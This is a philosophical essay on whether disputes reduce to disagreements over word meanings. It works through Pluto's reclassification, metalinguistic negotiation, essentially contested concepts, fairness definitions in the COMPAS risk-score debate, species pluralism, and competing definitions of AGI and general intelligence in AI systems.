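In 2006 astronomers agreed about Pluto's size, shape and orbit but still argued about whether it was a planet. Their dispute looks verbal under the elimination test, but the claim that it reduces to definitions also requires that nothing important remains to be settled once the parties have distinguished the meanings. The astronomers knew they were deciding what a word should mean, and they considered the decision important enough to vote on.

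### The vote on Pluto

For most of the twentieth century nobody needed a definition of "planet", since anyone could list the nine. Then astronomers began to find other icy bodies beyond Neptune, and in 2005 a team led by Mike Brown announced one, later named Eris, that seemed to be larger than Pluto. (It turned out to be slightly smaller but more massive.) According to Rudolph's *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), the consensus was that any scientifically respectable definition would have to either exclude Pluto or include many more planets.

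The International Astronomical Union, which approves official names in astronomy, took up the question at its meeting in Prague in August 2006. A first draft would have produced twelve planets, including the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon. Many members disliked it, and on 24 August those in the room, a few hundred out of some nine thousand, voted for a stricter definition. In the solar system, a planet is a body that

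1. orbits the sun,
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two criteria but fails the third, because it shares its region with a belt of other bodies. The union put it in a new class of "dwarf planets", which do not count as planets despite the name.

Alan Stern, who led the New Horizons mission to Pluto, objected that the earth and Jupiter also share their orbits with asteroids. That is a fair complaint about the word "cleared", but the third criterion still picks out a real and very large gap. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated in 2006 that the earth has about 1.7 million times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, whereas Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of everything else in its own.

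In 2017 Kirby Runyon, Stern and others proposed a geophysical definition instead, under which a planet is any body too small ever to have undergone nuclear fusion but massive enough for gravity to make it round, whatever it orbits. By this definition the solar system has at least 110 planets, including Pluto, Ceres and the earth's moon. It suits people who study mountains, ice and atmospheres, because in those respects Saturn's moon Titan is more like the earth than Jupiter is. People who study how planetary systems form have more use for a word that distinguishes bodies that dominate their orbits from those that don't.

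In 2019, Philip Metzger and colleagues argued that astronomers kept calling asteroids planets long after learning that asteroids share their orbits, and stopped only in the 1950s, when they learned more about what asteroids are like. Anyone can check this against the old journals. If it is true, it weakens the International Astronomical Union's appeal to tradition, but it doesn't settle what astronomers should call a planet now.

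### Disagreement without a shared meaning

A supporter of the union's definition who says "Pluto is not a planet" and a supporter of the geophysical definition who says "Pluto is a planet" can both be right, each in their own sense. Many philosophers would conclude that the two either do not really disagree or must mean the same thing by "planet" after all. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) deny that these are the only options in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*.

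They find the same choice throughout moral philosophy. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where moral words track a different property from the one they track here. Suppose "morally right" means something like "producing the most happiness overall" on Earth and "in accord with Kant's categorical imperative" on the twin planet. Bob, from Earth, says lying to make people happy is often morally right. Chris, from the twin planet, says it never is. They seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons infer that they mean the same thing by "morally right". A. J. Ayer accepted the same link between disagreement and meaning but drew the opposite conclusion. His theory implied that people who call thrift a virtue and people who call it a vice are not contradicting each other, so he conceded that "one really never does dispute about questions of value", which amounts to the reduction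 claim for all of ethics.

Plunkett and Sundell's argument against the link has five premises:

1. Two people disagree when they accept things that conflict, such as incompatible beliefs or plans.
2. People can communicate what they accept without literally saying it.
3. One thing they can communicate in this way is a view about how to use a word.
4. They can do so while meaning different things by that word.
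5. How people use a word can matter enough to be worth an argument.

If the premises are true, two people can have a real disagreement, and one worth having, without a shared meaning.

The first premise is that disagreement lies in people's attitudes, not in their sentences. On this view, David Lewis and Hegel disagree about philosophical method though they never exchanged a word. For the second premise, Plunkett and Sundell imagine one person saying that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom and another replying, "No, there are two." On a standard though contested theory of number words, the first sentence literally means "at least one" and the second "at least two", so both are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first implied that there is exactly one proton and the second that there are exactly two.

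The third premise comes from an example by the linguist Chris Barker. Feynman is standing in plain view at a party, and a visitor asks what counts as tall around here. Somebody answers, "Feynman is tall." The visitor can already see Feynman's height, so the answer conveys only something about the local standard. Barker calls this a metalinguistic use of "tall", and a guest who replied "No, he isn't" would be disputing the standard. There may already be a fact about how the locals use the word. By contrast, suppose two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili, and he says that it is spicy and she says that it isn't. Their kitchen has no standard for "spicy" yet, so they are arguing about what it should be. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers argue over what a word should mean by using it in rival ways. It matters to the cooks because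 once everyone agrees that the chili is "spicy", nobody will add more chillies.

"Spicy" and "tall" vary with context, but the fourth premise requires a word that doesn't. Plunkett and Sundell use "athlete", from a debate that the philosopher Peter Ludlow heard on sports radio. The callers were arguing about whether a list of the century's greatest athletes should include the racehorse Secretariat. They all knew what the horse had won, but one side consistently applied "athlete" to animals and the other consistently refused to. This is evidence, though not proof, that they meant different things by the word.

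This premise is the most doubtful one, because an externalist could say that the callers' word has a single meaning, fixed by the wider community, and that one side is wrong about it. The premise is better supported in the case of Pluto, because both definitions are in print. Someone who thinks that planets form a natural kind could still say that one definition misdescribes that kind, but would then have to explain why membership in it depends on orbits rather than geology, or the reverse.

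Plunkett and Sundell also give an example with higher stakes. One speaker says that waterboarding is torture, following the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. Another says that it is not, following a definition the US Justice Department formerly used, which requires pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting damage to a bodily function. The speakers can know each other's definitions and still have to settle which one should govern the treatment of prisoners, so their dispute is substantive even if it is entirely about the word "torture".

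### "But we are talking about Pluto"

A planetary scientist who says that Pluto is a planet will probably insist that the claim is about Pluto, not the English language. In *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations*, Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023) develops this kind of resistance into two challenges for Plunkett and Sundell. They must explain why competent speakers don't notice what they are saying and communicating, and by what mechanism an apparently ordinary argument about chili becomes an argument about a word. She finds their answers unsatisfactory because she thinks they attribute too much ignorance to speakers about their own conversations. She also argues that people can convey views about a word only if they know that they are using it in different senses. On her view, metalinguistic negotiations are much rarer than Plunkett and Sundell believe.

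Plunkett and Sundell anticipated the first complaint in 2013. They answered that ordinary speakers are often wrong about how language works, and that Bob and Chris could hardly be expected to have intuitions about whether they share a concept or are promoting rival ones. They returned to the objection in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021) and granted that many speakers would strongly resist being told that their debate is about language.

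Their more helpful reply is an example from the earlier paper. Martha and George have to buy a car together, so they are arguing about whether Subarus are good cars, but what they care about is the purchase. Similarly, the radio callers could be negotiating the word "athlete" because they disagree about whether a horse deserves that sort of honour. If so, their feeling that the argument isn't "just about a word" accurately reflects what motivates them, even if it is poor evidence about the linguistics.

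Mankowitz (2021), in *How to have a metalinguistic dispute*, proposes that hearers work out the message through the kind of reasoning the philosopher Paul Grice described. For example, a caller might reason that everyone already knows how fast Secretariat ran, so a person who says "Secretariat is an athlete" must be recommending a use of the word "athlete" rather than telling anyone about the horse. This would work only if the caller has noticed that the facts are not in dispute, which is close to Odrowąż-Sypniewska's condition.

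Experts often know that they are using a term differently. Planetary scientists, for example, must have known since 2006 that "planet" has rival definitions, so the objection has little force in their case. The objection is more serious for researchers who have not noticed that they use a term differently. On Odrowąż-Sypniewska's view, they are not negotiating at all, and may simply be misunderstanding each other.

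Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, say that they have rarely tried to prove that a particular dispute is a negotiation over what a word should mean. They have mostly argued that it could plausibly be one. That is enough to block the inference that people who disagree must mean the same thing by their words, but it doesn't show how common such negotiations are, so the theory shouldn't be used to count them.

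### The critic and the painting

Sundell later went further, arguing that disputes about taste and beauty could all be metalinguistic and that the word "beautiful" is in itself no more evaluative than "tall". Marques (2017) replies in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for disagreeing about value.

To show that it is not sufficient, she imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise an exceptional painter. The painter seduces him, and he writes that her painting is beautiful. His reasons for using the word serve the interests of the people in the conversation, but they have nothing to do with the painting. If "beautiful" carries no aesthetic standard of its own, people could negotiate its use entirely on such grounds without saying anything about beauty.

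Marques argues that it is not necessary, because two people who never meet can agree about all of a painting's formal features and still disagree about whether the painting is beautiful. They have no common project that requires them to use the word "beautiful" alike, and they may not disagree about how anyone should use it. She also cites experiments by Shen-yi Liao, Louise McNally and Aaron Meskin, which suggest that the standard for words like "beautiful" depends less on the immediate conversation than the standard for "tall" does.

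Plunkett and Sundell can answer part of this. They treat disagreement as a state that people can be in without talking, so Bob and Chris already disagree, before they meet, about which concept should guide people's conduct. This explains how two strangers who have never met can disagree, but it doesn't address the possibility that they agree about the word and disagree about the painting. One could reply that the critic's case is abnormal, and that a negotiation over "beautiful" is about beauty whenever views about beauty motivate it. This doesn't help much, because the views about beauty then explain the disagreement, which is more or less what Marques says.

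She seems to be right about the stronger thesis. The 2013 argument still holds, since it requires only that *some* real disagreements occur between people who mean different things by the same word. Neither side's view of aesthetics supports the reduction claim, because on both views the parties still have something to argue about after they have sorted out their definitions.

### When the parties dispute what kind of dispute it is

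Sometimes one side says the argument is about facts and the other says it is about how to describe them. Rudolph's main example is the 1619 Project, a 2019 *New York Times Magazine* collection that places slavery at the centre of American history. In its opening essay, Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that the colonists declared independence from Britain in large part to protect slavery. Five historians wrote to the magazine demanding corrections. They said the errors were "matters of verifiable fact" and could not be called interpretation. The project's defenders said the dispute was about interpretation.

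Rudolph approaches such cases with a formal model of conversation. In Robert Stalnaker's theory, the people in a conversation share a set of possibilities for how the world might be, and each accepted assertion removes the ones in which it is false. An assertion in a negotiation over meaning would remove none, since the parties already agree about the world. Rudolph therefore has the speakers share a set of pairs, each combining a way the world might be with an interpretation that assigns meanings to words. Suppose that everyone knows where Buffalo is and knows that the official Midwest census region excludes the state of New York. If someone says "Buffalo is in the Midwest", the sentence rules out only the interpretations on which "the Midwest" leaves Buffalo out. If the speakers had agreed to follow the census, the same sentence would make a factual claim.

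In this model, whether a sentence is factual or interpretive depends on what the speakers have left open, and a single speaker can leave an interpretation open. The side that calls a dispute interpretive will therefore nearly always be right about that. Rudolph recognizes that this looks too easy. Someone who says that broccoli is a fruit and, when told it has no seeds, rejects that way of classifying fruit has turned an error into a negotiation over what "fruit" should mean. Someone who says that an adult citizen isn't an eligible voter, and then explains that only landowners ought to count, has done the same with "eligible voter".

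Her answer is that a person can be right about the kind of dispute and still have chosen a bad interpretation. She gives four grounds for criticising one:

- It departs from common usage for no good reason. (Campaigners who said that a husband could rape his wife departed from common usage, and from the law, for a very good reason.)
- It makes a moral wrong harder to recognise.
- It groups things in a way that has no scientific point.
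- The speaker adopts it in bad faith and would reject it in another setting.

The historians could therefore be wrong to call the dispute factual but right to reject Hannah-Jones's description. Rudolph also suggests that people who insist such a dispute is about facts may mean the rival interpretation is so unreasonable that it *ought* not to be open.

This is persuasive about broccoli. It is less so about the American Revolution, where Rudolph assumes that the two sides agreed about the colonists' professed views and differed over what "primary reason" and "the colonists" require. But there is a question underneath that lists of professed views don't answer. Would the planters of Virginia have supported independence if they had not feared that Britain would interfere with slavery? Historians can disagree about that without using the words "reason" or "motive", so the dispute is probably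 at least partly factual. (The magazine eventually changed "the colonists" to "some of the colonists", which it called a clarification.)

Under Rudolph's model, classifying a dispute as "interpretive" also gives little support to the reduction claim. If anyone can make a dispute interpretive by adopting an odd meaning and sticking to it, then counting such disputes is a poor way to estimate how many experts agree on the facts.

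### Essentially contested concepts

The union's vote at least gave astronomers an official meaning for "planet". No vote would do the same for "democracy". The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason for this in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), where he described evaluative concepts whose proper use competent speakers dispute without end. He set seven conditions:

1. The concept appraises. To call a state a democracy is normally to credit it with an achievement.
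2. The achievement is complex, in this case perhaps a mixture of free elections, equal citizenship and popular participation in government.
3. People can rank the parts differently, and no ranking is absurd at the outset.
4. The achievement is open, so that new circumstances can change what counts as an instance in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use, and maintains its own use against theirs.
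6. All the parties trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they acknowledge.
7. Their continuing competition plausibly helps to preserve or develop the exemplar's achievement.

Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confusion, in which people merely attach one word to several ideas. His other examples were art, social justice and the Christian life.

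An ambiguous word such as "bank" fails nearly all of these conditions. Nobody who uses it for the side of a river thinks financiers are misusing it, and a subscript or an extra word clears up any confusion. Subscripts would not settle a dispute over "democracy", however. Suppose two people call rule by elected representatives democracy<sub>1</sub> and rule by citizens' assemblies democracy<sub>2</sub>. Each still wants the plain word for the system they favor, because it implies approval. Their dispute can also pass the elimination test, since they can still disagree about whether a country ought to move power from its parliament to its citizens' assemblies.

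"Planet" is not essentially contested in Gallie's sense either. People are fond of Pluto, but calling something a planet doesn't praise it, and the rival definitions don't derive from a common exemplar in the way he meant. Many arguments over what a word should mean are therefore of a more ordinary kind, which a committee can sometimes settle.

The sixth condition is the hardest to apply. For democracy, Gallie pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, which is so vague that two parties could both claim it while admiring quite different events. Calling a concept "essentially" contested is also a strong claim. Centuries of argument about art are some evidence that people will never stop arguing about it, but they don't show that the concept makes agreement impossible. Researchers should hesitate before applying the label to their own terms, since they can use it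 as a respectable excuse for not trying to settle their disagreements.

### Two definitions of a fair risk score

"Fair" has several of the features that interested Gallie, and a 2016 dispute is a useful example because both sides stated precisely what they meant by the word. Courts in Broward County, Florida, were using COMPAS, a program sold by the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 with whether they were charged with new crimes over the next two years. ProPublica called the program biased, reporting that among defendants who were not charged with a new crime, it had labelled about 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, but only about 23% of the white ones.

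Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same for both groups. About 63% of the black defendants who received one went on to reoffend, as did about 59% of the white defendants who received one. The company judged fairness by whether these rates were similar.

Both sets of figures were correct on the data they used, and simple arithmetic explains how they could be. Alexandra Chouldechova set it out in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

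FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For any group of defendants,

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend;
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to label high-risk;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk.

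Northpointe wanted equal positive predictive values (PPVs), and ProPublica objected mainly to unequal false positive rates (FPRs). Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend, and the program labels 70% of them, or 350, high-risk. Those 350 must be 60% of everyone it labels high-risk, so it labels about 583 people, of whom about 233 do not reoffend. That is 47% of the 500 non-reoffenders, which is the group's FPR. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The program labels 280 of the 400 reoffenders high-risk and about 467 people in total, of whom about 187 do not reoffend. The FPR is therefore 31% of the 600 non-reoffenders.

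The gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from the base rates. Changing the program could close it, but only by making something else unequal. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 31% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the program would have to miss 53% of that group's reoffenders, against 30% in the second group. If it still missed 30% in both groups, a high-risk label would have to be right 69% of the time in the first group, against 60% in the second. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores as well as labels. Their result holds unless the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly.

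The two sides had explicit definitions and could each accept the other's numbers, but they still disagreed. They were partly negotiating over the words "fair" and "biased", which neither wanted to give up. Even without those words, a county would still have to decide whether to accept that people who don't reoffend will be labeled high-risk more often in one group than in the other. A judge may use that label when deciding whom to release. Defining the terms more carefully showed people that they had to choose, but it did not remove the disagreement.

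Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica, in preparing some of its data, had mistakenly applied the two-year limit only to people who did not reoffend. This raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36% to about 45%. Correcting the mistake also lowers the PPVs, but it barely changes the false positive rates, on which ProPublica based its main complaint.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel questioned whether unequal false positive rates are a sign of discrimination. If more people in one group are near or above the threshold for a high-risk label, that group will usually have a higher false positive rate, even when the program assesses every individual's risk accurately and by the same standard. Brian Hedden gave an example in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Each person in two rooms holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor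 uses that mark as its prediction. No one is treated unfairly, but if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, the false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs can all differ between the rooms. Hedden concluded that most of the proposed statistical criteria, including equality of these three measures, are not necessary for a predictor to be fair.

This is a good argument against defining fairness as equal error rates. It doesn't clear COMPAS, because we don't know defendants' true chances of reoffending, and the records show arrests and charges, which depend partly on where the police look. But it does show that people can give reasons for and against a definition of "fair", and that some reasons are better than others. That would be hard to explain if each side had only been announcing how it meant to use the word.

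### Choosing a meaning, keeping several, or retiring the word

Philosophers call the deliberate attempt to assess and improve concepts "conceptual engineering." Plunkett and Sundell distinguish what they call conceptual ethics, the question of which concepts people should use, from the work of designing changes to concepts and getting people to adopt them. When researchers find that a key term in their field has several meanings, they can choose one, keep them all, or stop using the term.

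The International Astronomical Union voted for one definition of "planet". Choosing a single definition works best when some body has the authority to choose and the word is used mainly for one purpose. A court needs a single definition of torture, because it can't convict a person under one and acquit them under another. But a vote doesn't make the chosen definition useful to everyone. Some planetary scientists still publish papers that call Pluto a planet, and in Rudolph's imaginary exchange, the speaker who hears about the union's ruling answers that she doesn't accept it.

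Biologists still use many definitions of "species", more than twenty by some counts. Ernst Mayr's biological concept defines a species as a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with outsiders. This works for birds but does not apply to organisms that reproduce asexually. Phylogenetic concepts define a species as, roughly, the smallest group with a shared ancestry that biologists can tell apart from other groups. Ecological concepts define it by the way of life to which a lineage has adapted.

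Philip Kitcher defended this pluralism in 1984, arguing that biologists ask different questions and need different groupings to answer them. But it makes their results harder to compare. Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues found in 2004 that when biologists reclassified the same organisms under a phylogenetic concept, they counted about 48% more species on average. Two surveys of a forest could therefore report different numbers of species without any disagreement about the animals in it. Researchers who keep several meanings have to say each time which one they are using.

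Pluralism about species may also be premature. Kevin de Queiroz has argued that nearly all the rival species concepts share the idea of a lineage evolving separately from others, and that interbreeding, ancestry and ecology are different kinds of evidence for it. If he is right, biologists who thought they had different definitions of a species had different tests for the same thing, much as chemists in 1750 had different tests for water.

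In *Eliminative Pluralism* (1992), Marc Ereshefsky proposed that biologists replace "species" with separate terms, such as "biospecies" for interbreeding groups and "phylospecies" for groups defined by ancestry. Others have made similar proposals for "emotion" in psychology and for "concept". In *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism* (2017), Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers survey scientific concepts that have fragmented in this way and predict that more will follow. They argue that whether to drop a term depends on the debate as well as on the term. A biologist might therefore avoid "species" in a paper on bacterial evolution, where readers could easily misunderstand it, but use it without harm in a guide to garden birds.

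That seems better than a general ban, since a word that causes confusion in one discussion may be useful in another. It also explains why "fair" would be hard to retire. Statisticians can write "equal PPV" and "equal FPR" instead and lose nothing, and most of them now do, but the county still has to choose a threshold. Legislators also can't leave the meaning of a word in a statute to whichever biologist reads it. The US Endangered Species Act defines "species" to include subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations of a single species. No biologist would accept that as a theory of what a species is, but it lets officials protect grizzly bears in one region even when they are common in another.

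## Whether AI systems are intelligent

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary".

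They were arguing about the words "general intelligence" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which roughly means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Several companies say they are trying to build one. LeCun had in effect said that the dispute was about the meaning of words, and he seems to have been right about part of it.

### The argument without the two words

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's view that human intelligence seems general only to humans. He says people play chess badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He also points out that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what a cat can.

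Hassabis calls brains "extremely general". He grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it learns, but he thinks human brains and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards both as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

The elimination test bars "general" and "intelligence" and looks for a disagreement the two can still state. There are two obvious candidates:

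1. With unlimited time, memory and data, a human brain could learn anything computable.
2. With the time and memory it actually has, a human brain can do well at most possible tasks.

Hassabis asserts the first claim. LeCun accepted it in his reply, saying that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, though most of them horribly inefficiently. LeCun denied the second claim, using a calculation about eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the nerve can carry 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> different signals, and there are 2 to the power of *that* number of ways to sort the signals into two classes. LeCun estimated that 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits would describe every connection in a brain, so brains can produce at most 2<sup>3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup></sup> of those ways of sorting, a vanishingly small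 fraction.

But nearly all of those ways of sorting have no pattern, and nobody would want to learn one. The calculation shows that the brain can't do everything with the resources it has, which Hassabis had already granted. So both men accept the first sentence and reject the second, and they disagree about which one the word "general" should express. Their disagreement is verbal by even the simplest definition. Their exchange about chess is similar, because LeCun can be right that people play it badly and Hassabis can be right that it is amazing they invented it.

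Without the two words, LeCun and his critics at DeepMind still have several things to argue about:

- **Which methods will reach which abilities.** LeCun says that language models, which learn to predict text, will not lead to human-level abilities in the physical world. Adam Brown, a DeepMind researcher, argued against him in an earlier debate that simple next-word prediction produces complex abilities when developers scale it up enough. Hassabis compared today's models to brains, but he did not say in this exchange that training on text would be enough.
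- **How soon.** LeCun calls forecasts of a year or two "completely delusional". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in the same month that agents able to handle many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028.
- **What theory tells us about practice.** Hassabis treats the capacity to learn anything computable as the main point. LeCun thinks it says little about what a system will learn from the data and computing power that anyone can give it.

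The first two are disagreements about the future. LeCun and Brown could choose a household task and a training method, then wait to see whether a robot trained that way learned the task. LeCun's diagnosis therefore fits the dispute over the word "general" but not his wider dispute with DeepMind, which is about what to build and what will work.

### What each definition measures

Some researchers have defined intelligence precisely enough for others to see what would count as having more of it.

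Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

where

- π is the agent, represented by the rule it uses to choose each action from what it has seen so far;
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward;
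- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out a total reward above 1;
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ;
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ;
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment in E;
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's intelligence.

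The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 13-bit program 1/8,192, so success in the first counts eight times as much. The formula doesn't refer to human beings, which makes it close to what Hassabis calls universal intelligence.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum is infinite and no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in 2015 that this makes the measure "entirely subjective", since an odd enough choice can put almost any agent near the top.

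François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by success at a task, because a developer can produce that success with enough training data or by building in the solution. Under his definition, a system scores higher the further a task is from anything it has encountered, and lower the more practice and built-in knowledge it needed. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve from memory.

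*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, a "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th. Each label can apply to a narrow or a general system. The paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI overall, but as already Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays.

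*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors, defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results, and gives each ability 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

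The last kind of definition is based on the work AI can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that some forecasters instead ask whether AI could automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, even if employers chose not to use it. Such definitions measure something that matters to nearly everyone, but they combine ability with economics. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, and it can match people at things nobody pays for.

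### Two invented systems

An invented example shows how these definitions can disagree. Two systems take tests of three abilities, each marked out of 100.

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

System A has the higher average score, 63.3 against 60, but its lowest score is 10, while System B's is 60. B also needed only a hundredth as many training examples. Dividing each system's average by its number of examples gives about 0.06 points per example for A and 6 for B. This is only a crude stand-in for Chollet's measure, because B might have started with more built-in knowledge. An employer who needs only the first two abilities would prefer A, but one whose every task needs all three would probably find A useless.

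Hendrycks and his colleagues face this choice within a single definition. They report a total score over ten abilities, which works like an average, but they require an AGI to match an educated adult across the whole range. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth would score 90% and still lack an ability that every educated adult has.

If two people agree on all eight numbers in the table but disagree about which system is more intelligent, they are probably disagreeing about what "intelligent" means. They could easily have a substantive dispute as well, such as over which system would do better at a fourth ability after 100 examples. One might expect A's high scores to carry over, while the other might expect B to keep learning quickly. They couldn't settle that dispute by consulting the table or by agreeing on a definition of "intelligent".

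### One claim and six positions

In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones tried something similar with a claim about real systems, that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones groups published definitions by what they count as an achievement, adds the position that no shared definition is available or desirable, and examines what each implies about the claim.

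| What the definition counts | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on cognitive tasks | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Economic work | Undecided without evidence that the systems can replace workers broadly |
| Place on a scale of levels | No; the systems were "Emerging", below "Competent" |
| Match with an adult's mental abilities | No; they had serious gaps, especially in long-term memory |
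| Efficiency in learning new skills | No; the best 2025 contest entry scored 24% on puzzles that people find easy |
| Nothing, because no shared definition is possible or desirable | Declines to answer yes or no |

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which is ambiguous. It can mean that a system passes by beating the adult at enough separate tasks, or that it must match the adult's whole range of abilities, in which case one serious gap is enough to fail it. A speaker can, perhaps without noticing, give a system that meets only the first standard the credit due for meeting the second.

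The study has major limitations, most of which the paper states. One author chose the definitions, wrote the criteria for assessing them and did all the scoring. Nobody else has tried to reproduce the results. The claim is a composite of arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025, so it may not exactly match anyone's view.

The verdicts also rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The 24% came from a contest entry, not from the strongest commercial model at the time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such entries as running under strict limits on computing power.

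The more durable result is that the same evidence can support different verdicts. This gives some support to the first premise of the reduction claim, that the parties mean different things by a key term. It doesn't establish the second, that they disagree only because of that difference. The paper did not examine what particular opponents mean by the term, or what they believe under each other's definitions. Two economists could both adopt OpenAI's definition and still disagree about how many jobs a model can do.

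Aguilera Briones also considers the reply that the demanding definitions set the wrong standard. If a system does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it may seem pedantic to insist on human-like memory or skill at strange puzzles. Aguilera Briones treats this as a legitimate argument about which definition should have authority, and asks people to make it openly. They would then be negotiating what "AGI" should mean, and Aguilera Briones notes that the term has several features of Gallie's essentially contested concepts. People can still give bad reasons in such a negotiation, for instance by choosing the tasks after seeing which ones the system can do.

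### Does the word name one thing?

The definitions would matter less if all the abilities were correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain it. If AI systems show the same pattern, "intelligence" may name one thing, at least among those systems. Otherwise it may name more than one, as "jade" turned out to name two minerals.

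*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for such a factor in published test scores. Krakauer treated 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) as the tests. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

Nineteen of the models had scores on all five of Krakauer's core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two kinds of mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores, compared with the usual 40–60% in human testing. Part of the 90% arises because later models are better at everything, and when Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found 66%.

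The choice of definition may not make much practical difference on these tests. Models with a high average usually had a fairly good lowest score too, so ranking them by either score would often have produced a similar list. Systems as uneven as the invented System A were not typical.

The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is much weaker. On four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to sell models that work through a problem at length before answering. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four. Four models can differ along at most three independent directions, so the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. When Krakauer added models one at a time to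 a growing sample, the factor accounted for more than 90% of the variation at every step. He calls his conclusions provisional because the samples are small.

He also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. Once he removes it, most of the correlations between benchmarks turn negative, with an average of −0.24, but this is roughly what the arithmetic would produce anyway. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it leaves each model with residual scores that add up to about zero, so the average correlation has to be near −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The correlations between particular pairs are better evidence. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science (+0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (+0.53), which suggests two groups of abilities beneath the general factor.

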